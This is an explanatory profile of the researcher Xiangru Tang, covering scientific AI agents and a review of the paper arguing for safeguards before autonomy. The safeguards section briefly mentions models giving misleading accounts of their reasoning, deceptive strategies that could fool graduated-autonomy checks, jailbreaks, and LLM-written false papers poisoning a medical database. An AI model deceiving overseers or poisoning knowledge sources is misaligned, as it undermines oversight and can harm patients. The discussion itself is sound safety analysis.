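# Xiangru Tang: career, research on AI agents for science, and the case for safeguards before autonomy

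## Who is Xiangru Tang?

Xiangru (Robert) Tang is a computer scientist who recently finished a PhD at Yale University and builds AI agents for medicine, chemistry and biology. These agents are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and write prose or code. An agent is an LLM that can plan, use tools and act over many steps toward a goal. Researchers call an agent an AI scientist when it has scientific tools or data and can plan and carry out research. They compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

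Tang is first author of the papers on MedAgents, in which LLMs play medical specialists, ChemAgent, which keeps a library of worked chemistry steps, and BioCoder, a benchmark for bioinformatics code. Tang is also first author of *Risks of AI Scientists* (Nature Communications, 2025). Its thirteen authors argue that developers should put safeguards before autonomy, which is how much an agent decides and does without human approval. The call for restraint thus comes partly from people who build such agents, so what Tang has built, and how much of it is Tang's own work, is relevant to weighing the argument.

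### Education and posts

Tang earned a master's degree in computer science at Yale under the late Dragomir Radev, who worked on language processing, according to the June 2026 version of Tang's personal homepage. Tang has been a graduate affiliate of Grace Hopper College, one of Yale's residential colleges, since 2021, and joined the Gerstein Lab in September 2022, according to the lab's personnel list (Gerstein Lab, 2025). Mark Gerstein, who has run the lab since 1997, advised Tang's doctorate. Arman Cohan was adviser of record, the professor formally responsible for the student, and Tang names Smita Krishnaswamy as a close collaborator.

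Tang gives neither the date of the PhD nor the title of the dissertation. The Gerstein Lab website still listed Tang as a graduate student on May 31, 2026, so Tang may have finished around then, or the page may have been out of date. In March 2026, the *Xiangru Tang* page on dblp, a large public bibliography of computer science, listed no thesis. Tang describes current work only as "Now building something new" and names no company, product or partner. The homepage also lists no education before Yale.

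Tang has been a research scientist intern at Google, on work involving DeepMind, Search and Cloud, and before that was at Eigen AI, Microsoft and Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese venture capital firm. Tang's homepage gives no dates for any of these. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports Tang's research.

An older version of Tang's homepage lists four terms as a teaching fellow at Yale in 2023 and 2024, in courses on deep learning theory and on databases. Tang also helped organize a workshop on LLM agents at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, where an early version of the safeguards paper appeared. In May 2026, the Gerstein Lab website listed Tang as a mentor of seven students.

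Most of Tang's honors are prizes from workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to large conferences. These prizes usually carry less weight than the conference's own. *Step-Back Profiling* won the best paper award at a workshop on AI for research at IJCAI 2024, a general AI conference. The method condenses a user's history into a short profile of traits and preferences, which a model uses when writing for that user. Tang and colleagues tested it on a dataset they built of scientific writing by groups of authors, and on LaMP, a personalization benchmark, where it beat the comparison methods by up to 3.6 points. Tang does not name the papers that won two later prizes, a runner-up award at a 2025 ICML workshop and a best paper award at a 2026 AAAI workshop. Tang also lists no paper with the Yunfan "Rising Star" award from the 2025 World AI Conference.

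### Collaborators and credit

Gerstein's field is biomedical data science, and the laboratory gave Tang problems in that field to work on. Of the 20 graduate students on the laboratory's website in May 2026, 15 were in Yale's computational biology program and three, including Tang, were in computer science. Before September 2022, Tang's Yale papers dealt mainly with summaries, tables and prompts. Later papers dealt with clinical notes, bioinformatics code, molecules and proteins.

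After Radev, Cohan continued the language side of Tang's research. The student Leyao Wang names Cohan as a co-adviser at the Yale Natural Language Processing (NLP) Lab, and Cohan is a co-author of most of Tang's first-author papers since 2023. Tang and Cohan also studied whether benchmarks can be trusted. With Chunyuan Deng as first author, they and colleagues hid one wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly in 57% of cases and ChatGPT in 52%, which suggests that the test may have been in their training data.

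Wangchunshu Zhou works on agents more generally and is the last author of five of Tang's 2025 papers on agents and reasoning, including *Agent KB*, of which Tang is the first author. In this field, the last author is usually a senior researcher who guided the project, and the first author is usually the person who did most of the work.

Those conventions matter for a list as long as Tang's. The CSAuthors page *Xiangru Tang* lists at least 100 papers between 2019 and 2026. In March 2026, dblp had 119 entries, but it counts a preprint and its published version separately. Tang is first author on 30 of the 119. Merging duplicates and excluding 2019 and 2020, for reasons explained below, leaves 17 separate works, which is a better measure of what Tang has led than the total.

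Tang often shares first authorship. Tang's older homepage marks four equal contributors on ChemAgent, three on a survey of drug design and two on MedAgents. The author order can also change between versions. The 2023 preprint of ML-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning tasks, lists Yuliang Liu first and Tang second, while Tang's homepage lists Tang first and marks Tang, Liu and Zefan Cai as equal contributors. Some of Tang's first-author papers also involved teaching. Tang's only coauthors on MolLM, a model that combines text with the shapes of molecules, were Gerstein and two Yale undergraduates whom Tang advised.

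Tang is thirty-seventh of more than fifty names on the author list of *StarCoder 2*, a 2024 report on open models for writing code. The report came from BigCode, an open collaboration. The *Xiangru Tang* profile on Hugging Face lists both BigCode and BigScience, a similar venture. The author list is evidence that Tang took part, but it does not show what Tang contributed, and it would be a mistake to credit Tang with the model.

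dblp also misses things. It has the 2024 preprint of the safeguards paper but not the version in Nature Communications. It leaves out a 2024 paper in Nature Biotechnology on finding related proteins in large databases, where Tang is fourth in order but one of four equal contributors. Their method ran up to 28,700 times faster than HMMER, an established program for the task.

The oldest entries need a different check, because a bibliography can merge two people who share a name. dblp lists two papers from 2019 and several from 2020 under Tang, with varying affiliations. *Categorizing Offensive Language in Social Networks* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives Tang's address as Central China Normal University. *Multi-Granularity Modularized Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which describes a model trained on visual puzzles, gives the University of the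 Chinese Academy of Sciences. *FILM* (Tang and Aw, 2020), which presents a fast method for matching sentences, gives the academy's Institute of Computing Technology. *CUHK at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) places Tang outside the two Hong Kong departments that supplied most of the team.

Some of these papers are linked to each other. The Tang of *FILM* used an email account at the academy's university, and Jiyang Qi is a co-author of both the puzzle paper and a 2019 paper on generating code. Neither link connects the papers to Yale. The earliest paper on the Hugging Face profile is *DART*, a 2020 dataset for turning structured records into sentences, with Radev as first author and Tang seventh of 23. The profile has none of the four doubtful papers from 2020, but it also lacks MedAgents, which is certainly Tang's, so their absence proves little. The record fits either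 one student in China who worked with Radev's group before moving to Yale or two people with the same name. Until Tang or a co-author confirms which is true, the early papers are poor evidence for Tang's education or first interests.

### From faithful summaries to medicine

Tang's first clear line of research at Yale was on factual consistency, or whether a generated text agrees with its source. Around 2021, summarization models wrote fluent sentences that often misstated the article or conversation they were summarizing. Improving the models required a way to measure these errors. Researchers usually asked people to judge the summaries, but they had no standard method for doing so.

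In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2022), Tang, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues compared two ways for people to judge the factual consistency of summaries. Crowd workers evaluated the output of leading models on two collections of news articles, either by scoring each summary on a fixed scale (a Likert scale) or by picking the best and worst of several summaries (best-worst scaling). Best-worst scaling was more reliable on both collections, while the reliability of the Likert ratings depended heavily on the collection and the design of the task. The team then tried to improve both methods, with a longer rating scale and a new algorithm, called value learning, for turning best-worst choices into scores.

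The finding doesn't support using ranking for every purpose. A ranking only compares summaries with each other, so the best of a bad set may still be false. Someone deciding whether a particular summary is safe to publish needs to check it against its source.

*CONFIT*, also from 2022, moved from measuring factual errors to reducing them, this time in summaries of conversations. Tang, Arjun Nair and colleagues first classified the types of factual error and had people look for them in the output of existing models. They then used the most common errors to guide the training. The method is contrastive, meaning that the model is given incorrect summaries as well as the correct one. An extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, penalizes the model for failing to tell them apart. The incorrect summaries are "hard negatives", which closely resemble the correct summary except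 for the error. If Anna promises to return Ben's keys, for instance, a hard negative might have Ben returning Anna's. A second added term, which needs no human labels, trains the model to capture the key information exchanged between speakers.

The team tested the result on SAMSum, a set of chat-style dialogues, and AMI, a set of meetings. They reported that it significantly reduced every kind of factual error on both, and that it significantly outperformed the best earlier systems on two automatic scores, ROUGE and BARTScore, and in human evaluation. The human evaluation deserves the most weight because ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, and a summary that swaps the names Anna and Ben still shares nearly all of them.

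Such errors are more dangerous in medicine, where a doctor who relies on a summary of clinical studies may act on a claim that the studies never made. In *Aligning Factual Consistency for Clinical Studies Summarization through Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tang, Cohan and Gerstein applied CONFIT to two tasks, writing the conclusion of a study and a review of several studies. Their CONFIT model outperformed GPT-3 and the earlier leading models on the same datasets. They then had experts and crowd workers judge the summaries, and checked which automatic measures agreed best with those judgments. One candidate was QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the source. They used the measures that agreed best as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it try outputs and shift toward those that score well.

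The final summaries were more factual, and human annotators preferred them. The human evaluation was necessary because reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on a measure without making the model more accurate, even if the measure tracked human judgment before training.

Tang entered a related contest the same year with Gerstein and the two undergraduates from MolLM. The task was to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, and the team treated it as dialogue summarization, the problem CONFIT had addressed. They gave further training to a dialogue summarization model and to GPT-3, and they also tried GPT-4 without further training, putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The team finished fourth, and expert annotators judged the GPT-4 notes better than those of all the other baselines. Tang's next papers relied more on prompting existing LLMs well.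 MedAgents, which followed in November 2023, needs no training.

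## How do the coding and scientific agents Tang helped build work?

Tang's research on summaries relied on people to judge whether a summary was right. Code is easier to check because a computer can run it and compare the result with the correct one. Tang's two main coding benchmarks, both from 2023, use this method to test how well LLMs write code that researchers need, and the second also tests agents.

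### From writing code to running it

In *BioCoder*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLMs can write code for bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data such as DNA sequences. They narrowed 1,743 repositories, or collections of a project's code, to 28. From these they took 1,026 Python functions and 1,243 Java methods, which are small units of a program that each do one job. They added 253 problems from Rosalind, a website of bioinformatics exercises. The model has to write the missing code from a description.

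BioCoder uses fuzz testing, which runs code on many random inputs, because two correct programs can look too different to compare line by line. The tester puts the original function and the model's version into the same surrounding program, fills marked slots with random numbers, text or true-or-false values, and compares the outputs. If the function should count the letter G in a DNA sequence, for example, a version that skips the last letter would soon give a different count from the original. For the Rosalind problems, the tester compares the output with stored answers. Fuzz testing can miss an error that appears only on rare inputs, and if the original function has a bug, a correct version will fail.

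BioCoder scores models by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem passes every test. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, K)/C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. A model that gets 2 of 20 attempts right has a Pass@1 of 10% and a Pass@5 of about 45%.

GPT-4 did best, with a Pass@1 of 38% in Python and 45% in Java when the prompt included only the surrounding code that the function needed. With one prompt that included all the surrounding code, its scores fell to 11% and 1%. These scores are now out of date, but the errors help explain the work that followed. Across all the models, 62% of test runs failed because the code broke the rules of the programming language, and another 29% crashed. Fewer than 5% ran to the end and gave the wrong output. A programmer would have noticed most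 of these failures by running the code, but the models could not run it.

*ML-Bench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models with and without that ability. Its 9,641 examples come from 18 machine learning repositories. Most are for training models, and 260 are for testing. The task is to use an existing project correctly. For example, if a user wants an image generator to draw a girl riding a horse, the model must find the right file and write a command that runs it with the right settings. This can require a lot of reading, since an average repository has about 150,000 tokens, the pieces of words that LLMs process.

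In the first setting, the LLM writes a command or short program, and the testers run it on a computer they have already set up. In the second, an agent starts on an isolated computer without the necessary software. It has to install packages, download data and get the project running, but it can read files, run commands and try again after an error.

In the first setting, when GPT-4o received as much of the repository as would fit, it succeeded on 33% of first attempts and on 46% of tasks within five attempts. As an agent using a framework called OpenDevin, it succeeded on 76%. Computer science graduate students succeeded on 87%.

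The team attributes the agent's success to acting repeatedly and getting feedback each time. An LLM that writes a single command may refer to a file that doesn't exist, while an agent can list the files, read the error message and correct the name. The agents made fewer syntax errors and wrote less irrelevant code, but they made new mistakes, such as installing conflicting packages.

The comparison doesn't show how much feedback helped, because the team tested agents on only 68 tasks to save money and scored the final result of a long interaction instead of separate attempts. GPT-4's success rate also depended on the framework: it was 9% with AutoGen, 43% with SWE-Agent and 59% with OpenDevin. GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 13% of tasks with OpenDevin, and weaker models like it sometimes stopped early, so running code helps only if the model can use the results.

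Before an agent can fix a large program, it has to find the part that needs changing. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turns the program into a network of files, classes and functions, with links showing which parts import, call or inherit from others. An agent can start from a bug report and follow the links to code that the report doesn't mention. With an open model that the team trained further, LocAgent found the right file up to 92.7% of the time, at about 86% lower cost than comparable proprietary models. Tang is one of three equal first authors.

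### Medicine

Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) designed MedAgents to answer multiple-choice questions by giving a single LLM the roles of several medical specialists. It works in five steps. Suppose a question describes an office worker who has itchy eyes and sneezes every spring, especially on windy days, but has no fever. It asks for the most likely cause, and the options are a pollen allergy, a cold, influenza and dry indoor air.

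1. **Gathering experts.** The LLM chooses five specialties for the question, such as allergy, eye care and general practice, and two for the options, such as immunology and infectious disease.
2. **Analysis.** The LLM writes an analysis in each role. The allergy specialist might point to the season and the wind. The option specialists also see the question analyses.
3. **Summary.** In the role of a medical assistant, the LLM combines the analyses into a report.
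4. **Consultation.** Each specialist votes on the report. The infectious disease specialist might vote no because the report leaves out the lack of fever, which counts against influenza. The LLM revises the report, and the voting continues until everyone agrees or five rounds have passed.
5. **Decision.** The LLM reads the final report and chooses the pollen allergy.

The team tested MedAgents on samples of 300 questions from each of nine medical and biological datasets. With GPT-4, it averaged 86.7% accuracy, compared with 80.6% when GPT-4 answered directly. The best other method without worked examples, which samples five chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, averaged 83.0%. Adding worked examples to that method raised its average to 85.4%, so MedAgents had only a small lead over the strongest alternative.

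The discussion contributed little of the gain. In a separate test on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, step-by-step prompting scored 55%. Adding the specialists' analyses raised the score to 62%, adding the summary raised it to 65%, and adding the discussion raised it to 67%. MedAgents also uses more computation than the method with five samples, since it writes seven analyses and a report before the voting. Some of its advantage may come from this extra computation rather than from the roles.

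By 2025, models could do more of this reasoning without a framework. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), Tang, Daniel Shao and colleagues present a benchmark of 862 hard questions from eight datasets, originally named MedAgentsBench. They kept questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly, screened for signs that the questions had appeared in training data, and had four medical professionals check how much reasoning each required. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA set but 32.2% on the hard subset. Selecting questions that most models got wrong guarantees some of that drop.

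DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did exceptionally well on the benchmark. Some search-based agent frameworks also performed well for their cost. MedAgents had to divide the reasoning among roles because GPT-4 did not reason at length by default. Its lead over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that a team of specialists would improve a current model.

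### Chemistry and memory

ChemAgent saves its solutions to reuse in later problems. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed it for calculations in which an early mistake makes the later steps wrong. To find how much dissolved table salt raises the boiling point of water, for example, ChemAgent would split the problem into smaller tasks: convert the salt from grams to moles, account for each unit of salt separating into two ions, find the concentration and calculate the rise. If a task is still too hard, ChemAgent splits it again. Many other problems also require converting grams to moles, so saving that solution is useful.

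ChemAgent has three kinds of memory:

- **Planning memory** holds general strategies, such as which formulas to use and in what order.
- **Execution memory** holds solved tasks, each with its starting conditions, question and solution.
- **Knowledge memory** holds principles and formulas that the LLM writes down for the current problem. ChemAgent discards it afterwards.

The team fills the library from practice problems with known solutions. ChemAgent finds useful entries by converting each task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the cosine similarity between the new task and each stored one. For embeddings a and b, this is (a · b)/(|a| × |b|), and a score near 1 means the tasks are similar. ChemAgent retrieves up to four solved tasks above a set threshold, along with up to two plans. If there is no close match, the LLM invents and solves practice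 problems on the same topic. A separate step checks each solution for errors such as wrong units and can revise the rest of the plan.

The reported gain of "up to 46%" is in percentage points and comes from one of four sets of textbook problems. On that set, GPT-4 scored 28.21% when it saw a few worked examples and answered directly, and 74.36% with ChemAgent. The comparisons across all four sets say more about what ChemAgent adds:

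| Method, using GPT-4 | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Direct answers after a few examples | 19.48% |
| A few examples, with Python for calculations | 43.57% |
| StructChem, an earlier method for chemistry | 47.66% |
| ChemAgent without memory or checking | 49.22% |
| ChemAgent with memory but no checking | 52.12% |
| Full ChemAgent | 57.16% |

The full system beat StructChem by 9.5 points. Memory added 2.9 points and checking added another 5. Most of the gain over direct answers remained when the team removed both, so memory accounts for only a small part of that gain.

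ChemAgent's memory can also mislead it. In one problem it failed, it retrieved a solved example about compressing a gas. The new problem also involved compression, but without any exchange of heat, which changes the calculation. The similarity score didn't reflect this difference because the two problems were worded similarly.

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judges whether an agent completed a task, then writes short lessons from both successes and failures for later use. Most of the team worked at Google Cloud, and Tang is tenth of 17 authors, so Tang did not lead the project.

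On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. On one part of WebArena, the LLM's judgments of success were right only 72.7% of the time, but results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the share of software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 54.0% to 57.4%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data.

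### Eigen-1

Eigen-1, a September 2025 system later renamed *Eigen-Agent* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), combines several attempts at a problem with information from scientific papers. It is built on the LLM DeepSeek V3.1. Tang is one of four equal contributors and the corresponding author.

The system tries to reduce what the team calls the "tool tax". An agent that searches for information usually has to stop reasoning, write a query, read the results and find its place again. Eigen-1 handles the search with three components, each of which uses an LLM:

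- **The Monitor** checks the reasoning every 512 characters for signs of uncertainty. Each check overlaps the last by 128 characters so that it doesn't miss a sign that falls between them.
- **The Querier** turns the uncertain passage into a few search terms.
- **The Injector** shortens the results and adds them to the reasoning as if the model had just remembered to look something up.

In one example from population genetics, a model used the formula θ = 2Nμ, where θ measures genetic diversity, N is the effective population size and μ is the mutation rate. The correct formula for the problem was θ = 4Nμ, so the model's estimate of N was twice the correct value. With ordinary search, a model found the right formula but didn't apply it to the problem. Eigen-1 added the formula directly to the reasoning, and the model reached the right answer.

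Eigen-1 also improves its answers by comparing them. Five copies of the model, called Proposers, each write a solution, and a Corrector revises each one separately. The system then takes each solution in turn as the "anchor" and repairs it using the other four, for example by correcting a calculation or supplying a missing step. This differs from a vote, in which several weak solutions can outnumber a good one.

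An LLM then scores each solution from 0 to 5 for its logic, answer and explanation. The total is 0.2 × logic + 0.6 × answer + 0.2 × explanation. A solution with scores of 4, 2 and 4 gets 2.8, which is below the passing mark of 3, so it goes back to the Corrector with a suggestion. The LLM doesn't have the correct answer at this stage and can approve a mistake. Finally, a Ranker chooses one solution.

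The main test was 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions across many subjects. Experts had checked and corrected this subset; a 2025 audit by Skarlinski and colleagues concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Eigen-1 scored 48.3%, and at least one of five attempts was right on 61.7% of the questions. DeepSeek V3.1 alone scored 13.4%, and Grok-4, the best single model in the comparison, scored 30.2%. The fairest comparison is with SciMaster, another agent system using the same DeepSeek model, which scored 34.9%. Eigen-1's lead was smaller on two other benchmarks, about three points on each.

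Removing the new search method (the Monitor, Querier and Injector) left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.5%, but more than doubled token use, from about 219,000 to 461,000. Adding access to papers to a basic version with web search raised accuracy from 25.3% to 41.4%. Removing the repair step from the full system lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the repeated scoring and correction lowered it by 4.6.

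The team reported 48.3% as the highest score at the time, but it no longer shows the limits of what AI can do on such questions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, though that figure covers all subjects and so isn't directly comparable with Eigen-1's.

### From exam questions to research

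A high exam score is better evidence of an agent's knowledge and reasoning than of its ability to make a discovery. Someone has already chosen each exam question, supplied the relevant facts and found the answer, and those are often the hardest parts of research. Answering hard questions is still useful in science, and an agent that confuses two formulas will make a poor researcher.

Medical benchmarks have begun to address this. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a move from exam questions toward multi-stage diagnosis. In one newer benchmark of 12,163 cases, the model must ask a simulated patient for some of the information. In the MedAgents example above, the question already states that the office worker has no fever, which a doctor would have to think to ask about.

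Machine learning benchmarks have a similar gap. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) criticizes earlier tests for rewarding working code more than new methods. ML-Bench also tests whether agents can use other people's methods, since its tasks come from the instructions that accompany existing projects. Getting a project to run is part of research, but it happens after someone has come up with the idea.

CellForge comes closer to doing research. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models*, built a team of agents that designs models to predict how cells respond to drugs, genetic changes or immune signals. The agents first study the data and reproduce earlier methods. Agents with different specialties then propose designs and criticize each other's. A coding agent writes the program, trains the model and tests it on cell responses left out of its training data. Tang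 led the project, and three other equal contributors, Jiapeng Chen, Zhuoyun Yu and Yanjun Shao, developed the agent framework.

The resulting models competed with human designs but did not always beat them. On one set of genetic changes, CellForge's model had the highest correlation with the measured results, but it was worse than the best earlier methods at predicting the genes whose activity changed most. On a set of drug responses, it came second to CellFlow, a method people had designed for that problem. The team also replaced runs that failed to produce a trainable model, so these scores don't reflect how often CellForge fails.

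The team describes two human checks in CellForge, one of the research plan and one of the training program. If either check fails, the agents try again. A reviewer also verifies the earlier methods that CellForge uses for comparison. The test data came from real experiments, which makes the results stronger evidence than exam scores, but the team had not yet tested CellForge's predictions in new laboratory experiments.

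## Why does Tang argue for safeguards before autonomy?

If CellForge designs a poor model, researchers lose some time and computing power, but an agent that makes a similar mistake while controlling laboratory equipment could cause an explosion or release a pathogen. In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should control such risks before giving agents more freedom. The article, published on September 18, 2025, is a perspective, which argues for a position instead of reporting experiments.

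Tang is one of 14 authors who share this argument. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), had 13 authors and marked five as equal contributors: Tang, Qiao Jin, Kunlun Zhu, Tongxin Yuan and Yichi Zhang. Dov Greenbaum joined for the 2025 version.

Much of the concern Tang and his co-authors raise is that an agent can follow a correct procedure and still cause harm. It can complete every step of a chemical synthesis and still produce a toxic gas, just as a program free of syntax errors can still give the wrong output. An experienced chemist might foresee the danger, but an agent may lack the knowledge to do so. Tang and his co-authors also expect agents to become harder for people to monitor as the agents' abilities approach or exceed those of humans.

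### What could go wrong

Tang and colleagues sort the risks in three ways, first by the user's intent. Some users will openly ask for something dangerous. Others may "divide and conquer", asking for parts that look harmless but become dangerous together. An honest user can also cause harm if the agent takes a dangerous step toward a harmless goal.

They also sort risks by scientific field: chemical, biological, radiological, physical (such as a robot injuring someone), informational (such as leaked patient data) and emerging technology. Finally, they sort risks by what is harmed: the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy.

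A risk can have labels from all three lists. If a well-meaning chemist's agent releases a toxic gas, the harm is unintended, the field is chemistry, and the gas may affect both people and nature. Tang and his coauthors also cite research in which LLMs wrote false medical papers to corrupt a database of medical knowledge. In that case, the intent is malicious, the risk is informational, and the false papers could harm patients.

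The user's intent matters most for choosing a safeguard. An agent can refuse an openly dangerous request, but refusal doesn't help an honest chemist whose request is harmless. To catch someone who splits a dangerous request into parts that each look innocent, a safeguard has to connect the parts.

The classification includes both chemical weapons and job losses but doesn't estimate how likely or severe each risk is. A laboratory could therefore use it as a checklist, but not to decide which risk to address first.

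The authors then look for weaknesses in the five modules, or parts, of a typical agent:

| Module | What it does | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | Reasons and writes | Plausible but false statements, jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), weak reasoning, outdated knowledge |
| Planning | Divides a task into steps | Overlooks long-term risks, repeats strategies that fail, handles several goals badly |
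| Action | Carries out the steps | Too little supervision of tool use, few rules for how people and agents work together |
| External tools | Provide software and equipment, such as robotic arms | A wrong command can cause physical harm |
| Memory and knowledge | Supplies stored facts, past results and feedback | Gaps in safety knowledge, poor human feedback, missing or misread signals from the surroundings, unreliable sources |

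An error in one module can spread to the others. For instance, ChemAgent answered a test question incorrectly after retrieving a worked example for the wrong kind of gas compression. With the same error, an agent connected to a real compressor could have sent it the wrong command.

The three works the authors cite for weak reasoning date from 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models such as o3. Better reasoning would reduce some accidents, but it wouldn't resolve the authors' concern, because a more capable agent is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

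Tang and coauthors also state that unintended safety problems become more likely as AI systems become more intelligent. They support this with studies of LLMs that gave misleading explanations of their reasoning or used deceptive strategies. Those studies show that capable models can be hard to monitor, but they don't show that more capable agents have more laboratory accidents.

### From safe answers to safe actions

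The central claim is that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities". In the 2024 version, Tang and colleagues gave this duty to "the community", which made it less clear who was responsible.

The claim that safeguards should come before autonomy can mean two things. Tang and his coauthors write that developers must not accept serious risks for the sake of autonomy, but also that they must "balance" autonomy with security. If the claim means only that developers shouldn't accept serious risks, few people would disagree. If it means that they should delay more autonomous agents until safeguards are ready, Tang and his coauthors would need to compare the harm that the delay would prevent with the research that it would hold back, which they don't do. Their specific proposals fit a middle position, in which agents can act alone on low-risk tasks while people closely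 supervise the rest.

Tang and colleagues also want developers to move from output safety, which concerns an agent's final answer, to behavioral safety, which also covers its decisions and actions along the way. An action's safety can depend on the setting. Heating a flask is routine in many experiments but can start a fire if the flask holds a flammable liquid. A safeguard that checks only the agent's final report would act too late to prevent the fire.

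Tang and co-authors find four gaps in existing safeguards: too few limits on what agents can do, too few models built to control risk, too little expert knowledge, and tests that check only whether a model refuses harmful requests. Three earlier chemistry systems show how fair each criticism is.

Coscientist, the system described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), had some limits on its actions. Its planning model had four commands: search the web, run Python code, read documentation and perform an experiment. The Python code ran in an isolated container to protect the user's computer. But the experiment command could run newly written code on laboratory equipment, so the short list of commands did not tightly limit what Coscientist could do. In one set of experiments, people moved the plates of chemicals by hand but made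 none of the decisions.

ChemCrow had more safeguards than Tang and colleagues suggest. They describe a tool that reviews users' requests, while *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes checks on the molecule itself. When someone asks how to make a molecule, ChemCrow automatically compares it with lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients, and stops if it finds a match. It gives a warning if the molecule is similar to one on the lists, and it also checks for explosives. Before starting a synthesis on a robot, it asks the user for permission, which gives an honest user a chance to catch a mistake but doesn't protect against a malicious one.

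Bran and colleagues also disagree with the call for more safeguards, at least for their own system, ChemCrow. They consider extensive measures "not currently essential" because ChemCrow's risks resemble those of the separate tools it uses, which are already available. They would reconsider if new tools added notable risks. They note that someone with access to the tools could probably get the same results without ChemCrow, but they also write that it makes chemistry easier for non-experts. If so, combining the tools could create a new danger by helping a malicious user who lacks the skill to use them separately.

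SciGuard is the only system that Tang and his coauthors credit with a model specialized in controlling risk. *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a layer between the user and the scientific tools. It assesses the user's intent, checks chemical databases and regulations, and then helps or refuses. An LLM rated replies to 432 harmful requests on a scale where 5 is completely harmless. SciGuard, using GPT-4, scored 5.00, compared with 4.92 for ChemCrow and 4.89 for GPT-4 alone.

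These scores support the complaint about tests. GPT-4 was already so close to the maximum that the test left little room to measure improvement. The test also used written replies, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent would operate equipment safely.

The systems differed more clearly in a second test, which used jailbreaks. GPT-4 scored 4.33 alone and 5.00 with SciGuard. Mixtral, a weaker open model, scored 2.85 alone and only 3.43 with SciGuard. The safeguard therefore depended heavily on the LLM running it. Tang and his colleagues acknowledge that SciGuard relies partly on what users tell it, which may be false, and that it can block safe substances or miss dangerous ones.

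### The triadic framework

Tang and colleagues propose a triadic framework covering the people who build and use agents, the agents themselves, and the environments in which agents act.

Under the rules for people, developers would need certification before building an AI scientist, as car manufacturers must meet safety standards before producing vehicles. Developers would also receive ethics training, keep detailed records, and let independent auditors check their security. Users would have to complete training and pass a test to get a license, as drivers do. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review research projects, much as institutional review boards (IRBs) review studies involving patients.

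Certification could cover a lot of harmless work. The authors define AI scientists broadly enough to include agents that only analyze data on a computer, so Tang and the CellForge team would apparently have needed a certificate before building CellForge. They vary an agent's freedom according to risk, but the authors don't say whether low-risk developers would face lighter requirements.

The second part, agent alignment, aims to make agents act as people intend. Developers can already filter an LLM's training data or train it to follow written principles. Tang and his co-authors consider this insufficient for agents, because a series of harmless actions can become harmful in a particular setting. They want agents to learn from records of how experts work. A biologist studying a genetic variant, for example, may read earlier papers, look at similar variants and then consider how the gene interacts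 with others. Experts would give feedback on whole sequences of actions, and developers would use this feedback to train models that score an agent's research strategy.

The main obstacle is a lack of data. Scientists publish their results but rarely record each decision, failed attempt and choice of tool. Tang and his coauthors suggest observing experts, logging their work automatically, and creating artificial scenarios with ambiguous instructions or hidden dangers. An agent could also ask for a demonstration when it lacks knowledge.

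To find remaining problems, Tang and co-authors call for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave dangerously. The testers would need to know both security and the relevant science. They would start with small departures from a procedure and build up to safety failures that involve several steps. They would examine how the agent uses tools as well as what it writes.

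Under graduated autonomy, an agent would start with restricted, low-risk tasks and get a wider scope as it meets safety measures. If the restrictions reduce its performance, a human expert would review the balance between safety and performance. The authors don't specify the measures, the scores an agent would need, or when it would lose autonomy after a failure. Good behavior on easy tasks is also limited evidence of how an agent will behave on harder ones, especially if it can learn the deceptive strategies the authors warn about.

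The third part, agent regulation with environmental feedback, covers what happens as the agent works. The agent would first try its plan in a simulation, where a mistake causes no real harm. A second AI system, called a critic model, would check its output for errors. The agent would need approval from human experts before using any critical tool, or whenever it had too little data to support an action. For urgent decisions, it could choose from actions that people had approved in advance, which would leave more time to assess decisions with long-term effects.

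Until better safeguards exist, the authors recommend an interim strategy: more expert supervision, with autonomous operation only in well-understood, lower-risk situations.

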